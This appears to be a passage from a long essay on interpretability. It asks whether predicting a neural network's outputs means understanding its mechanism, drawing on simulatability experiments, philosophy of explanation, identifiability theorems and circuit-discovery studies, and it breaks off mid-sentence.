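The last apartments were unusual. One had a single bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model greatly overpriced it because it adds $350,000 for each bathroom. People who could see the model's weights stayed closer to its inflated price than people who couldn't. The researchers ran three more experiments to find out why.

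| Experiment | People | New feature | Were people who saw the weights worse at correcting the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | None | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices a tenth as high, closer to the US median | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before seeing the model | No clear difference |
| 4 | 800 | Some people got a warning about unusual apartments | Yes without the warning, no clear difference with it |

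The most likely explanation is that the weights distracted people from the strange layout, since a simple warning removed the difference. Anchoring may also have contributed in the first two experiments. People who understood the model correctly predicted its high price, then had that number in front of them when they estimated the price themselves. People who couldn't see the weights seem to have assumed that the model would account for the odd layout. Their guesses of the model's price were too low, which made them worse at predicting the model but better at pricing the apartment.

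Someone can therefore get better at predicting a model's output while getting worse at noticing its errors. But the participants were laypeople working with one simple model, and transparency did help the researchers, who used the model's weights to find apartments it would get wrong.

### Do explanations help?

Hase and Bansal tested explanations of neural networks, which are too complicated for people to read directly. Their 32 participants were undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One network judged whether movie reviews were positive, and the other judged from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000. The explanations came from five methods:

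- LIME, as described earlier, approximates the network near one input with a simple formula.
- Anchor finds a rule that almost guarantees the same output.
- The prototype method shows the most similar known case.
- The decision boundary method shows a series of edits that would flip the output.
- The composite method combines the other four.

The table gives people's accuracy before they saw the explanations and the change in percentage points afterwards. Bold marks the statistically significant results. The first two columns group people's answers by type of data, and the last two group the same answers by type of test.

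| | Reviews | Personal records | Forward simulation | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before explanations | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +1.0 | **+11.3** | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | **+9.5** |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only two of the 20 changes are significant, and at the usual 5% threshold about one would be significant by chance even if no method worked. The margins of error are around ten points, so the experiment could easily have missed modest benefits. People's ratings of the explanations also didn't predict how much the explanations helped them.

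Language models can explain their answers in ordinary sentences, which might make their other answers easier to predict. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) tested this with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. For example, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca, and explained that people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork. A reader would then expect GPT-4 to answer that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it answered that pork belly isn't hard to find.

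On a set of yes-or-no questions, people used models' explanations of their own answers to infer how the models would answer follow-up questions. These inferences were correct about 80% of the time. That figure covers only the follow-up questions that the explanation seemed to answer, so a model that followed its own explanations would have scored close to 100%. How plausible people found an explanation had almost no correlation (0.01) with how well it predicted the model's answers. Training models to give explanations that people like may therefore not make the models easier to predict.

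Chen and colleagues didn't measure how well people would have done without the explanations. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) added this baseline in a study with 28 people. Each participant saw GPT-4's answer to a question and predicted its answer to an altered version, first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or roughly 15 more correct answers out of 700. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Hong and Roth present the gain in accuracy as a modest benefit, but the much larger rise in confidence is worrying, because the explanations mostly made people feel that they could predict the model without making their predictions much better.

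### Programs that predict other programs

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so most recent studies use language models as the predictors. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran the largest of the studies described here. They asked 18 models to make yes-or-no judgments, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and to explain them. Five other models then predicted the answers for similar cases, with and without the explanations. To compare results that start from different baselines, Mayne and colleagues divide the improvement by the largest improvement possible:

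normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For instance, going from 90% to 92% is a gain of 0.02/0.10 = 20%. Across the 18 models, explanations produced gains of 11% to 37%, or about 4 to 11 percentage points of raw accuracy.

This is much better evidence that explanations carry useful information, but that information isn't necessarily about the model's own reasoning. Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one written by an unrelated model that had given the same answer. For OpenAI's GPT-5 family, the gain fell only from 35.9% to 31.7%, and the drop was smaller for the other families. So a model's own explanations do seem to carry some information about it that an outsider's don't, but around 90% of the benefit comes from having any sensible explanation of the answer.

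Depending on the model, between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight ahead and kill four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men.

The benefit may not extend to less structured tasks. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) finds that ordinary explanations of unusual behaviour and mistakes on open-ended prompts didn't help any of five predictor models. Explanations from models trained to explain themselves helped weak predictors but made strong ones worse, because they were specific, confident and often wrong.

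It is also unclear whether programs are good substitutes for people. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people about what an explanation implies roughly as often as people agreed with each other. But when Hong and Roth asked for guesses about a model's next answer, their language-model judge matched people's guesses only about 60% of the time, and on yes-or-no questions coin flips would match about half the time. Explanations improved their language-model judges' accuracy by 15 to 30 percentage points and people's accuracy by two.

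Tests that use a language model as the predictor call for caution because the model can often solve the original task itself. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict the outputs of text classifiers, using examples that each classifier got wrong half the time. A predictor that always gave the true answer would therefore score 50%. On several datasets, predictors scored above 70% when given only the task and the category names, without explanations or examples of the classifier's behaviour, so they must have made many of the same mistakes. Adding explanations usually changed their predictions very little, although it helped more on hard tasks, such as telling anger from annoyance.

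An obvious fix is to replace category names such as "surgeon" and "dentist" with "Class 0" and "Class 1", so that the predictor has to learn what each label means from the examples and explanations. But Poché and colleagues found that this rewards explanations for revealing the category names. They tested a useless explanation that only names the category the classifier chose, and it beat every real method. Because it revealed that Class 0 meant "surgeon", the predictor could go back to classifying the texts itself. They recommend including this explanation as a baseline in future tests and using more examples that the classifier gets wrong, since the right answer doesn't help predict the classifier's output on those.

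## Predicting correctly without knowing the mechanism

Poché and colleagues tested language models, some of which predicted a text classifier's outputs by classifying the texts on their own, with no information about how the classifier worked. Philosophers of science were debating whether being able to predict something means understanding it long before classifiers were trained.

### The symmetry thesis

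*Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (Hempel and Oppenheim, 1948) holds that people explain an event by deducing it from general laws and the facts of the case. For example, a pipe burst last night because water expands when it freezes, the pipe was sealed and full of water, and the temperature fell well below zero. Anyone who had known all this in the evening could have deduced that the pipe would burst. On this view, an explanation and a prediction have the same logical form and differ only in whether the event has already happened. Philosophers call this the *symmetry thesis*, and Gall's definition resembles it.

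In 1965 Hempel divided the thesis into two claims. He defended the first, that every adequate explanation could have served as a prediction. He was less sure of the second, that every adequate prediction could serve as an explanation, which is the claim relevant here.

The standard counterexample is a barometer. When its reading drops sharply, a storm usually follows, so a sailor can use the reading to predict the storm. But the reading doesn't explain the storm, and pushing the needle down wouldn't start one, because a fall in air pressure causes both the low reading and the storm.

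Defenders of the thesis reply that "a storm follows a falling barometer" isn't a real law. Hempel said much the same about the small spots inside the cheeks that precede a measles rash. A doctor can predict the rash from the spots, but Hempel suggested that people may refuse to call this an explanation because they doubt that the rash always follows, since a small local inoculation might produce the spots without the disease. This reply is reasonable, but it reintroduces causation. Hempel tests whether the regularity is a law by imagining that someone produces the spots artificially, which is an intervention. Without such interventions, a doctor who knows only the regularity will predict the rash as well as one who knows about the virus.

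The flagpole example, usually credited to the philosopher Sylvain Bromberger, is harder to answer because its law is as strict as any. Suppose the sun's angle makes every shadow twice as long as the object is tall. A surveyor can deduce the length of the shadow (20 metres) from the height of the pole (10 metres), or the height from the length. Both deductions are equally certain, but the pole's height explains the shadow's length and not the other way round.

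Hempel considered a similar case, in which someone deduces a pendulum's length from the time it takes to swing, and thought common sense gave no clear ground for refusing to call this an explanation. Bas van Fraassen argued in 1980 that whether such a deduction explains anything depends on context. In his story, a man builds a tower just tall enough for its shadow to reach a certain terrace at sunset, so the shadow does seem to explain the height. Critics answer that the man's plan, which he made before there was any shadow, explains the height. Philip Kitcher tried to rule out the backward deduction without mentioning causes. In his view, explanations come from whichever small set of argument patterns covers the most facts. Accounts of how poles were made cover more facts than deductions from shadows, because they also work for poles in the dark.

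Kitcher's reply is the most promising of these, but it keeps the link between explanation and deduction by adding a condition that many correct predictions don't meet. The surveyor who measures shadows gets every height right but, by Kitcher's standard, doesn't explain any of them.

### Two programs with the same outputs

For machines, the argument doesn't depend on intuitions about the word "explain". It has two premises and a conclusion:

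1. To predict a system's output for any input, a person needs only the function that the system computes.
2. Different mechanisms can compute the same function.
3. Therefore, a person can predict every output without knowing which mechanism produces it.

The first premise is true almost by definition, because the function is the full record of which output goes with which input. The second needs only one example. Here are two programs that add three numbers:

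| | Program 1 | Program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First step | m = a + b | m = b + c |
| Second step | output = m + c | output = a + m |
| Output for (1, 2, 3) | 6 | 6 |
| Same input, with m set to 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Same input, with m doubled | 9 | 11 |

Both programs give the same output for every input, so a person who knows only that the output is a + b + c can predict both perfectly. But she can only guess what happens when m is 0.

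The last two rows also show the limit of the first premise, which covers only changes to the input. Suppose each program multiplies m by a weight, normally 1, and an engineer changes the weight to 2. The function a + b + c no longer predicts the output, and Gall's definition mentions changes to parameters as well as inputs. A defender of Gall could therefore insist that real predictive ability includes predicting the effects of internal changes. On that reading the argument fails, since anyone who can predict "3" for one program and "1" for the other knows something about how they differ inside. But Gall's two senses then go together only because the test of prediction has become a test of causal knowledge. Most of the tests in the previous section involved questions about inputs.

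### What outside experiments can establish

Several general results describe how much someone can learn about a system from its inputs and outputs.

In *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956), Edward Moore studied machines with a finite number of internal states. Each input moves the machine to a new state, and the output depends only on the state. For example, two lamps might each have one button. The first lamp has two states, off and on, and each press switches between them. The second cycles through four states, one per press, and is lit in the second and fourth. If both lamps start in an off state, no sequence of presses can distinguish them.

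Moore proved that no finite experiment can identify a completely unknown machine, because some other machine would give the same results during the experiment and behave differently later. For example, a lamp with thousands of states might fail to light only after the thousandth press. But he also proved that a finite experiment can identify the whole machine, apart from the names of its states, if the experimenter knows how many states there are, can get from any state to any other, and knows that no two states behave alike. The four-state lamp breaks the last condition, because its first and third states behave alike. Without that condition, she can at most find the smallest machine with the same behaviour, and the real one may have more states.

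Rudolf Kalman obtained a related result for linear systems in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems* (1963). Such a system keeps a list of internal values x, which it updates at each step from an input u, and it produces an output y:

next x = Ax + Bu

y = Cx

Kalman showed that inputs and outputs determine only the part of a system that the input can influence and that can influence the output, and they determine that part only up to a change of coordinates. For example, suppose a system has one internal value, x, with next x = 0.5x + u and y = x, where u is the input and y is the output. A second system stores twice that value as z, with next z = 0.5z + 2u and y = 0.5z. If both start at 0 and receive the same inputs, their outputs will always be the same. Now suppose the first system also had a value w, with next w = 3w + u and no effect on y. The record of inputs and outputs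 would not change, even though each step would triple w and add the input.

Ned Block's 1981 paper, *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, describes an imaginary machine that holds an hour-long typed conversation by looking up its replies. Its programmers have stored every sensible conversation of that length. At each turn, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the way this one has and types the next line. Block concluded that the machine isn't intelligent, however well it converses. This section needs only the weaker conclusion that a conversation alone can't reveal whether a machine reasons or looks things up.

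Nobody could build Block's machine. Even if the human had only ten sensible things to type at each of 100 turns, the table would need at least 10¹⁰⁰ conversations, and the observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms. A machine of ordinary size that converses well therefore can't be using a complete table. But this inference relies on the machine's size, which is a fact about its inside, and size can't rule out a table for small tasks, since a table for the sum of three digits needs only 1,000 entries.

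A recent result covers noisy neural networks, which give different outputs on different runs. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, compare a network whose four units feed back into each other with a chain that passes signals in one direction. Both produce the same outputs with the same probabilities at the moment when they respond. They prove that any network with feedback has a one-way twin that matches its outputs for any chosen number of steps. They also give a formula for how much evidence a claim about a mechanism requires:

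average number of trials ≥ log(1/α) / D*

Here α is the acceptable chance of a false claim, and D* is the average information each trial gives for distinguishing the true mechanism from the most similar one for which the claim is false. If the experimenter only sets inputs and reads outputs at the response time, D* is 0 for the feedback network and its twin, so no number of trials is enough. Recording one internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials, and recording all four units gives the same odds after about four trials.

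Internal access helps a lot in this case, but partial access may not be enough. The two networks differ in *integrated information*, a quantity that one theory identifies with consciousness. It is 0.28 bits for the feedback network and 0 for the chain. When He and colleagues left one unit of a similar network unrecorded, networks whose integrated information differed by as much as 1.13 bits produced identical one-step recordings.

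### Modular addition

Modular addition works like adding hours on a 12-hour clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add the numbers 0 to 58 this way, and reported two different algorithms, learned by different networks. Both algorithms first place the numbers around a circle.

The *Clock* algorithm adds angles. On a 12-hour face, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. They add up to 390°, which is the same direction as 30°, where the 1 is.

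The *Pizza* algorithm finds the point halfway between the two numbers, which is inside the circle. For 10 and 3, this point is at 15°. For 5 and 8, which also add up to 1, it is at 195°, on the same line through the centre. Every pair that adds up to 1 has its halfway point on this line, and each other answer has its own line, so the network only needs to find the line nearest the halfway point. The method works poorly for numbers on opposite sides of the face, such as 1 and 7, whose halfway point is the centre. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some nearly are. The networks compensate by using several circles, with the numbers in a different order around each.

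A network gives every possible answer c a score and picks the highest. For one circle, where w sets the spacing of the numbers, the scores are:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The Clock and Pizza algorithms both give the right answer the highest score, but the Pizza scores have an extra factor that shrinks when the inputs a and b are nearly opposite on the circle. An observer can therefore distinguish the algorithms by their scores, but not by their answers alone. In the network that Zhong and colleagues identified as a Pizza, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in scores from a single circle, and the Clock formula for about 75%.

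McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) dispute this interpretation. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, they argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem identifies a number from its remainders by elimination. Suppose a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder narrows it to 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second to 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is in both lists. In the networks, each group of neurons similarly gives more weight to some answers than others, and together the groups single out the right one.

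Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) go further in *On the geometry and topology of representations* and conclude that the Clock doesn't arise in practice. They downloaded networks that Zhong and colleagues had trained and found that the supposed Clock represents pairs of numbers in the same disc shape as the Pizza. This is a serious challenge because the evidence comes from the original networks as well as many new ones. But the claim that the networks share an algorithm still has to be compatible with the different results Zhong and colleagues got when they cut the networks down.

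The researchers in this dispute could predict the networks' outputs from the start, because there are only 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible questions and anyone who can add on a clock face knows the answers. Two years later, they were still arguing about how the networks produced those answers.

### When several mechanisms fit the inside too

The dispute about modular addition suggests that even full access to a network may not settle how it works. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* tests this on networks small enough for a computer to check nearly every possible explanation. The task is XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and there are several natural algorithms for it. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs aren't both 1. Another checks whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is. When both inputs are 1, the first algorithm's two checks give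 "yes" and "no", while the second's give "no" and "no", so the mechanisms are different even though the output is the same.

The researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, and tried two strategies for explaining it:

- *Find the circuit first.* A *circuit* is a part of the network that might do the task by itself. They ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network deleted, and 85 of them computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each circuit's neurons as logical steps. There were 536 consistent readings per circuit on average, or 45,543 in total.
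- *Start with an algorithm.* They took two candidate algorithms and searched for neurons that matched the steps under every interchange intervention (swapping in values from another input). They found 159 perfect matches, with some for each algorithm.

Larger networks had more explanations. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. No network had exactly one explanation with the first strategy. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four tasks, presumably because the network had less spare capacity.

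These counts are somewhat inflated because a circuit with one unnecessary connection counts separately from the same circuit without it. They also include parts that can compute XOR on their own but that the intact network may not rely on. Still, the 159 matches passed a demanding causal test, and they included two different algorithms. The explanation is therefore non-identifiable by that test, even though the researchers had complete access to the network.

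Tiny networks trained on XOR might be unusual, so it matters whether language models behave the same way. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-2, an early language model, on sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi, where the model must identify who receives something. They took a version with about 32,500 connections between its components and searched for a small set that could do the task with all the others set to zero. They then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing connections from the first set. The two searches found circuit A, with 1,158 connections, and circuit B, with 1,289. Both circuits chose the right name every time, and they shared only 96 connections.

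Chen and colleagues explain this by the way a language model adds up contributions from its components. The model has so many connections that vast numbers of subsets contribute nearly the same total. The choice of name doesn't change as long as the total stays on the same side of a threshold.

Their figures, however, count against treating A and B as two independent mechanisms. When they removed A from the model, 93% of B remained, but accuracy fell to 46%, about what guessing would give. Either the 96 shared connections are vital or the rest of the model interferes with B. They also found a circuit of just three connections that was right 87% of the time alone. Removing any one of the three from the full model made almost no difference, which they take as evidence that no single component is essential. But removing any two cut accuracy to about 31%, so the model depends heavily on this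 small group. They could find good circuits without the three connections only after splitting the task by the order of the names.

Yavuz changed a model's answer to a Lion King question from Scar to Simba by overwriting 12 neurons, and also tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 to see how many neurons were needed. For the Lion King question, four neurons were enough in one model, seven in another and eight in the third. In 17 of the 28 cases where overwriting the full group changed the answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone.

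Much of this may reflect how close the model already was to changing its answer. Suppose each of 12 neurons pushes the answer by 1 unit. If the original answer leads by 4.5, any five neurons can overturn it, so two separate groups of five could each do it. If it leads by 7.5, it takes eight neurons, and any two groups of eight out of 12 must overlap. Yavuz's data fit this pattern, with separate subsets in 13 of 15 cases with a small lead but in only 4 of 13 with a large one. However, the study is small and he chose the cutoff between small and large leads after seeing some of the data, so this explanation is only plausible.

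Other evidence suggests that a strict enough test can single out one circuit. He et al. studied the same kind of name task in GPT-2 and five models of identical design that differed only in their random training seed. They looked for the smallest set of *attention heads*, components that move information between words, that carried the answer in interchange interventions. GPT-2 needed three heads. In each of the other five models, exactly one pair of the 144 heads was enough. Described this way, the mechanism was unique within each of those five models but differed between models with almost the same accuracy (98.9% to 99.8%).

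Tests confirmed 220 of 223 claims about circuits in language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters. This result is compatible with the findings about multiple circuits. A claim that three or fewer heads can carry the answer is true if any one set of three can, so confirming it doesn't rule out other sets.

### Whether hidden differences matter

The difference between two mechanisms may not matter if their outputs never differ. Someone who only wants to add three numbers, for example, can use either program. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* allows that, on a pragmatic view, an explanation may be good enough if it helps people predict and control a system. It compares this to classical mechanics, whose Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions.

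The comparison fits some cases much better than others. Using both versions of mechanics seems harmless, since no experiment can distinguish them. The two programs, however, can be told apart by overwriting a single value. Their difference stays hidden only while nobody changes their internals, and engineers routinely change the internals of networks by compressing them, retraining them and editing their activations.

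When Zhong and colleagues cut down their networks' representations of the numbers to three circles, the network they called a Clock still got every answer right, while the Pizza's accuracy fell to 91.4%. People who knew only that both networks could add would not have expected this difference, whether or not the two share an algorithm at some level. Haavelmo's driver has the same problem when a mechanic alters the engine. Control engineers worry about hidden values like w for a related reason. In a real machine, a quantity that triples at every step will eventually overheat or break something, and the equations in which it has no effect on the output will then stop being true.

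This reply has limits. If nobody will ever modify the programs, a person who knows that they compute a + b + c has everything she needs to predict their outputs. Even if someone does modify them, many changes will affect both programs in the same way, but she can't know in advance which changes will do so, because that depends on the mechanism. Sometimes the mechanism is itself what someone wants to know about, as in He and colleagues' example of an audit to find out whether a harmful mechanism lies behind harmless behaviour.

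### Many circuits, or one described too finely

The number of mechanisms also depends on how finely someone describes them. Both programs for a + b + c add two neighbouring numbers and then add the third, so described this way they are the same. Researchers who count many circuits in language models may likewise be counting trivial variations of one mechanism.

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) make the best case for this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They used a copying task in which a model sees a sequence like A B C D, some unrelated words, and then A B C, and has to continue with D. They varied only how common the words were in the model's training data, using four levels of frequency and a mixture of all four. For each of these five conditions, they ran three searches in each of five models, which produced 75 circuits.

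Circuits for different frequencies had different connections, as though the model handled rare and common words separately. To test this, the researchers started with the connections that appeared in all five conditions, and added the ones that appeared in only one. If those extra connections were specialised, they should mainly help with words of that frequency. The researchers measured this as

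transfer efficiency = average gain in the other conditions / gain in the original condition

In the largest model, the extra connections raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points in their own condition and by 73.3 points in the others, a transfer efficiency of 97%. The smallest model had the lowest transfer efficiency, at 81%. Repeating a search under the same condition also gave different circuits. In the largest model, the circuits from three searches had only 21% to 27% of their connections in common, but they worked equally well on each other's test questions. Much of the variety therefore comes from the search method, which has to pick among nearly interchangeable connections.

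Bayat Makou and colleagues also checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small models to answer either by copying from the prompt or by recalling a memorised table, depending on a cue. Separate ablations confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two methods. In those six, the connections specific to one method didn't help with the other at all.

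This is good evidence that different circuits needn't mean different mechanisms, but transfer shows only that two circuits give the right outputs for the same inputs. Both programs for a + b + c would pass that test perfectly. Interchange interventions are more informative because they compare internal values. When the researchers swapped activations between sequences of rare and common words, the output followed the swap at least 94% of the time in all but the smallest model. But these results come from layers near the end of each model, such as layer 23 of 24. By then the model may already have computed the answer, so a successful swap could mean only that it stores answers in the same form for both kinds of sequence, even if it computes them differently.

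The result also comes from a task chosen because it needs the same computation every time. A smaller set of experiments on grammar showed a similar pattern, but other tasks may not. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) finds that circuits for different versions of one task can share few connections and work poorly on each other's examples. This suggests that a model sometimes uses several mechanisms for what people consider a single task.

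How detailed a description should be depends on which changes someone wants to predict. "It adds two neighbours and then the third" is true of both programs and covers every input, but someone who wants to predict the effect of setting m to 0 needs to know which two neighbours are added first.

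## Knowing the mechanism without being able to predict

The symmetry thesis also implies that anyone who can explain an event could have predicted it. In 1959 the philosopher Michael Scriven attacked this half of the thesis with a medical example. Paresis, a form of paralysis and dementia, develops only in people with untreated syphilis, but most people with untreated syphilis never get it. In the usual version of the example, a mayor's earlier syphilis seems to explain his paresis, even though his doctors couldn't have predicted that he would develop it. Kitcher cites this as a leading example of how people explain very unlikely events.

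Suppose a quarter of patients with untreated syphilis develop paresis. The best a doctor can do is predict "no paresis" for everyone, which will be right for 75 patients in 100 and wrong for the 25 whose paresis the syphilis explains.

Hempel replied that syphilis alone doesn't explain paresis, any more than buying a ticket explains winning a lottery. A full explanation would include whatever set the mayor apart from other patients, and doctors who knew that could have predicted his illness. This reply fails if it is a matter of chance which patients fall ill, because then nothing set him apart. The philosopher Wesley Salmon held that an explanation should get the probability right, and that a high probability doesn't make it any better.

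*Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation* defends the link between explanation and prediction, and proposes judging explanations by the new, testable predictions they generate. The syphilis explanation of paresis does well on this test. It implies that treating syphilis early prevents paresis and that people who never had syphilis won't get it, although we can't use it to predict which syphilis patients will.

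But the doctors know only one cause of paresis, not the steps from that cause to the disease. A better test is a system in which someone knows every step.

### Systems with no hidden steps

A *cryptographic hash* is a function that turns any message into a short code. SHA-256, a widely used one, has a public specification. It cuts the message into blocks and puts each block through 64 rounds of simple operations, such as shifting bits and adding numbers. The code for "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the code for "Hello" begins 185f8db3. The two messages differ by a single bit, but someone who knows the whole specification and the first code still can't predict the second without doing the calculation, which would take 16 hours by hand at 15 minutes per round.

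Cryptographers haven't proved that no shortcut exists, but the practical evidence against one is good. Bitcoin pays people to find inputs whose SHA-256 codes are unusually low, and they search by trying enormous numbers of inputs.

The *logistic map* is much simpler. With its one parameter, r, set to 4, it turns a number x between 0 and 1 into the next number by the rule

next x = 4x(1 − x)

The eighth step gives 0.448 if x starts at 0.300 and 0.719 if it starts at 0.301. On average an error doubles at every step, so an error of 10⁻¹⁰ grows to about 2³³ × 10⁻¹⁰ ≈ 0.86 after 33 steps. Since x can only be between 0 and 1, the forecast is useless by then.

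A change of variable shows where the doubling comes from. If x = sin²(πt), one step of the rule gives 4 sin²(πt) cos²(πt) = sin²(2πt), so each step simply doubles t. After n steps,

xₙ = sin²(2ⁿπt₀)

This formula is a shortcut that gives the thousandth value without the 999 before it, but only to someone who knows the starting value with extraordinary precision. Measuring the starting value ten times more precisely extends the prediction by only about 3.3 steps. The map is therefore hard to predict because a person can rarely know the input well enough, whereas the hash is hard to predict because she has no shortcut, even though she knows the input exactly. She can still predict the map's long-run averages, for instance that x will be below 0.1 about 20% of the time, much as the doctor can predict how many patients will develop paresis.

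Lipton's large linear model, with its readable weights, is hard to predict because it takes so much arithmetic, not because of scrambling or chaos. With 10,000 inputs, a person who spends five seconds on each multiplication and addition needs about 14 hours to work out the score. Predicting a change in the score is much easier. If one input rises by 3 and its weight is 0.2, the score rises by 0.6, whatever the other 9,999 inputs are. Gall's phrase "given a change in input" might require only this kind of prediction. But an analyst who wants to know whether the change will push an applicant over the cutoff also needs the original score.

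### What Rice's theorem rules out

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no method can work out from the code what every program will do. If some programs have a particular property of input-output behaviour and others lack it, no procedure can correctly determine from the code of every possible program whether that program has the property.

The proof uses Alan Turing's 1936 result that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will finish. Suppose a procedure could tell whether any program outputs 7 for every input. For any program P, we can write a program Q that ignores its input, runs P, and outputs 7 when P finishes. Q outputs 7 for every input if P finishes, and outputs nothing if P runs forever. Using the procedure on Q would therefore tell us whether P finishes, which contradicts Turing's result.

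Because the procedure gets the complete code, the theorem is about the limits of knowing a mechanism. But its scope is narrower than people sometimes suggest:

- It concerns only what a program computes. Whether the code has more than 100 lines is easy to check, and so is whether the program finishes within 1,000 steps on a given input.
- It concerns one procedure for all programs. A person may still be able to prove what a particular program does, or find a method for a restricted class of programs.
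- It requires an answer every time. A procedure that sometimes answers "don't know" can be correct whenever it does commit itself.
- It assumes that programs can use unlimited time and memory. A network of fixed size with a finite number of possible inputs is outside its scope, because someone could in principle try every input.

Rice's theorem doesn't show that any particular neural network is unpredictable. Checking every possible input can take far too long, but that is a practical limit rather than a logical one.

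### A microprocessor and a worm

Neuroscientists rarely know every step of a mechanism and have to work it out from experiments. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried standard neuroscience methods on the MOS 6502, an early home computer chip that engineers already understood. They simulated all 3,510 transistors while the chip ran three video games, including Donkey Kong and Space Invaders, and disabled the transistors one at a time.

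Some transistors were necessary for one game but not for the others. Such a transistor performs an elementary operation, such as part of an addition, that happens to matter in that game, though a neuroscientist might mistake it for a "Donkey Kong transistor". The causal finding is correct, but it barely helps predict whether a fourth game would run without the transistor. Engineers, who know what operations the chip performs, could predict this much better. The study is therefore evidence against treating a list of causes as an understanding of the mechanism, but not against the value of understanding it.

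Biologists have a similar problem with *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a roundworm about a millimetre long. They published the first wiring diagram of its nervous system in 1986. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* (Sar, Patton and colleagues, 2026) reports that the worm has only 302 neurons, with 6,393 chemical connections and 890 electrical ones, but describes the exact relationship between its wiring, neural activity and behaviour as unresolved.

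Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, tested how well the worm's wiring diagram predicts how its neurons respond to one another. They stimulated neurons one at a time in 113 worms and recorded how the others responded, which covered 23,433 pairs of neurons. They then compared these responses with a simulation based on the wiring diagram. The simulation identified some of the pairs with strong responses, but its R² over all pairs (1 would be a perfect match) was below 0, which means that guessing the average response for every pair would have been more accurate. Agreement was still poor after the researchers adjusted the strength and sign of each connection to fit their measurements.

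Part of the reason is that neurons also release chemicals that drift to other neurons without passing through any connection in the diagram. In mutant worms that lack one form of this signalling, predictions from the wiring were somewhat better, though still bad. The worm is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears, because a complete map of the connections isn't a complete account of the mechanism. These results don't show how well someone with the complete account could predict the responses.

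Prediction has improved with a model fitted to recordings of moving worms instead of derived from the wiring. Cohen and Dunkel (2026), in *Predicting and controlling nonlinear neuro-mechanical locomotion dynamics*, write that nobody had an end-to-end model for predicting behaviour from neural activity. Their model converts recordings of 12 neurons into the worm's movements, and treats the switches between crawling forward, reversing and turning as random. They also calculated which patterns of activity should steer a worm along a chosen path, and offer these as a guide for future experiments.

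If a model that includes the real wiring succeeds, that doesn't show that the wiring explains the success. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) connected the worm's wiring diagram to a simulated fly's body and trained an artificial network to turn the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The simulated fly walked much like a real one, but they concluded that they had learned nothing about either animal from the model.

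### Neurons with readable meanings

The diagram of an artificial network includes every signal. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) notes that researchers understand a trained network's mathematics exactly but don't understand why it produces the behaviour they see. One way to explain the behaviour is to work out what each neuron represents. For years this looked hopeless because many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. The best-known example is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

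In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the American AI startup Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers, including himself, had misread such neurons. He now thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects V shapes, and that many neurons that seem to have several meanings began with one and later gained related ones. For example, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself".

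He has applied the same approach to language models. In 2023, when he worked at OpenAI, the company used GPT-4 to write an explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* acknowledged that the vast majority scored poorly. The Hindustan Times reports his new result for the same model, and the essay gives an estimate for a more recent one, Qwen3-32B:

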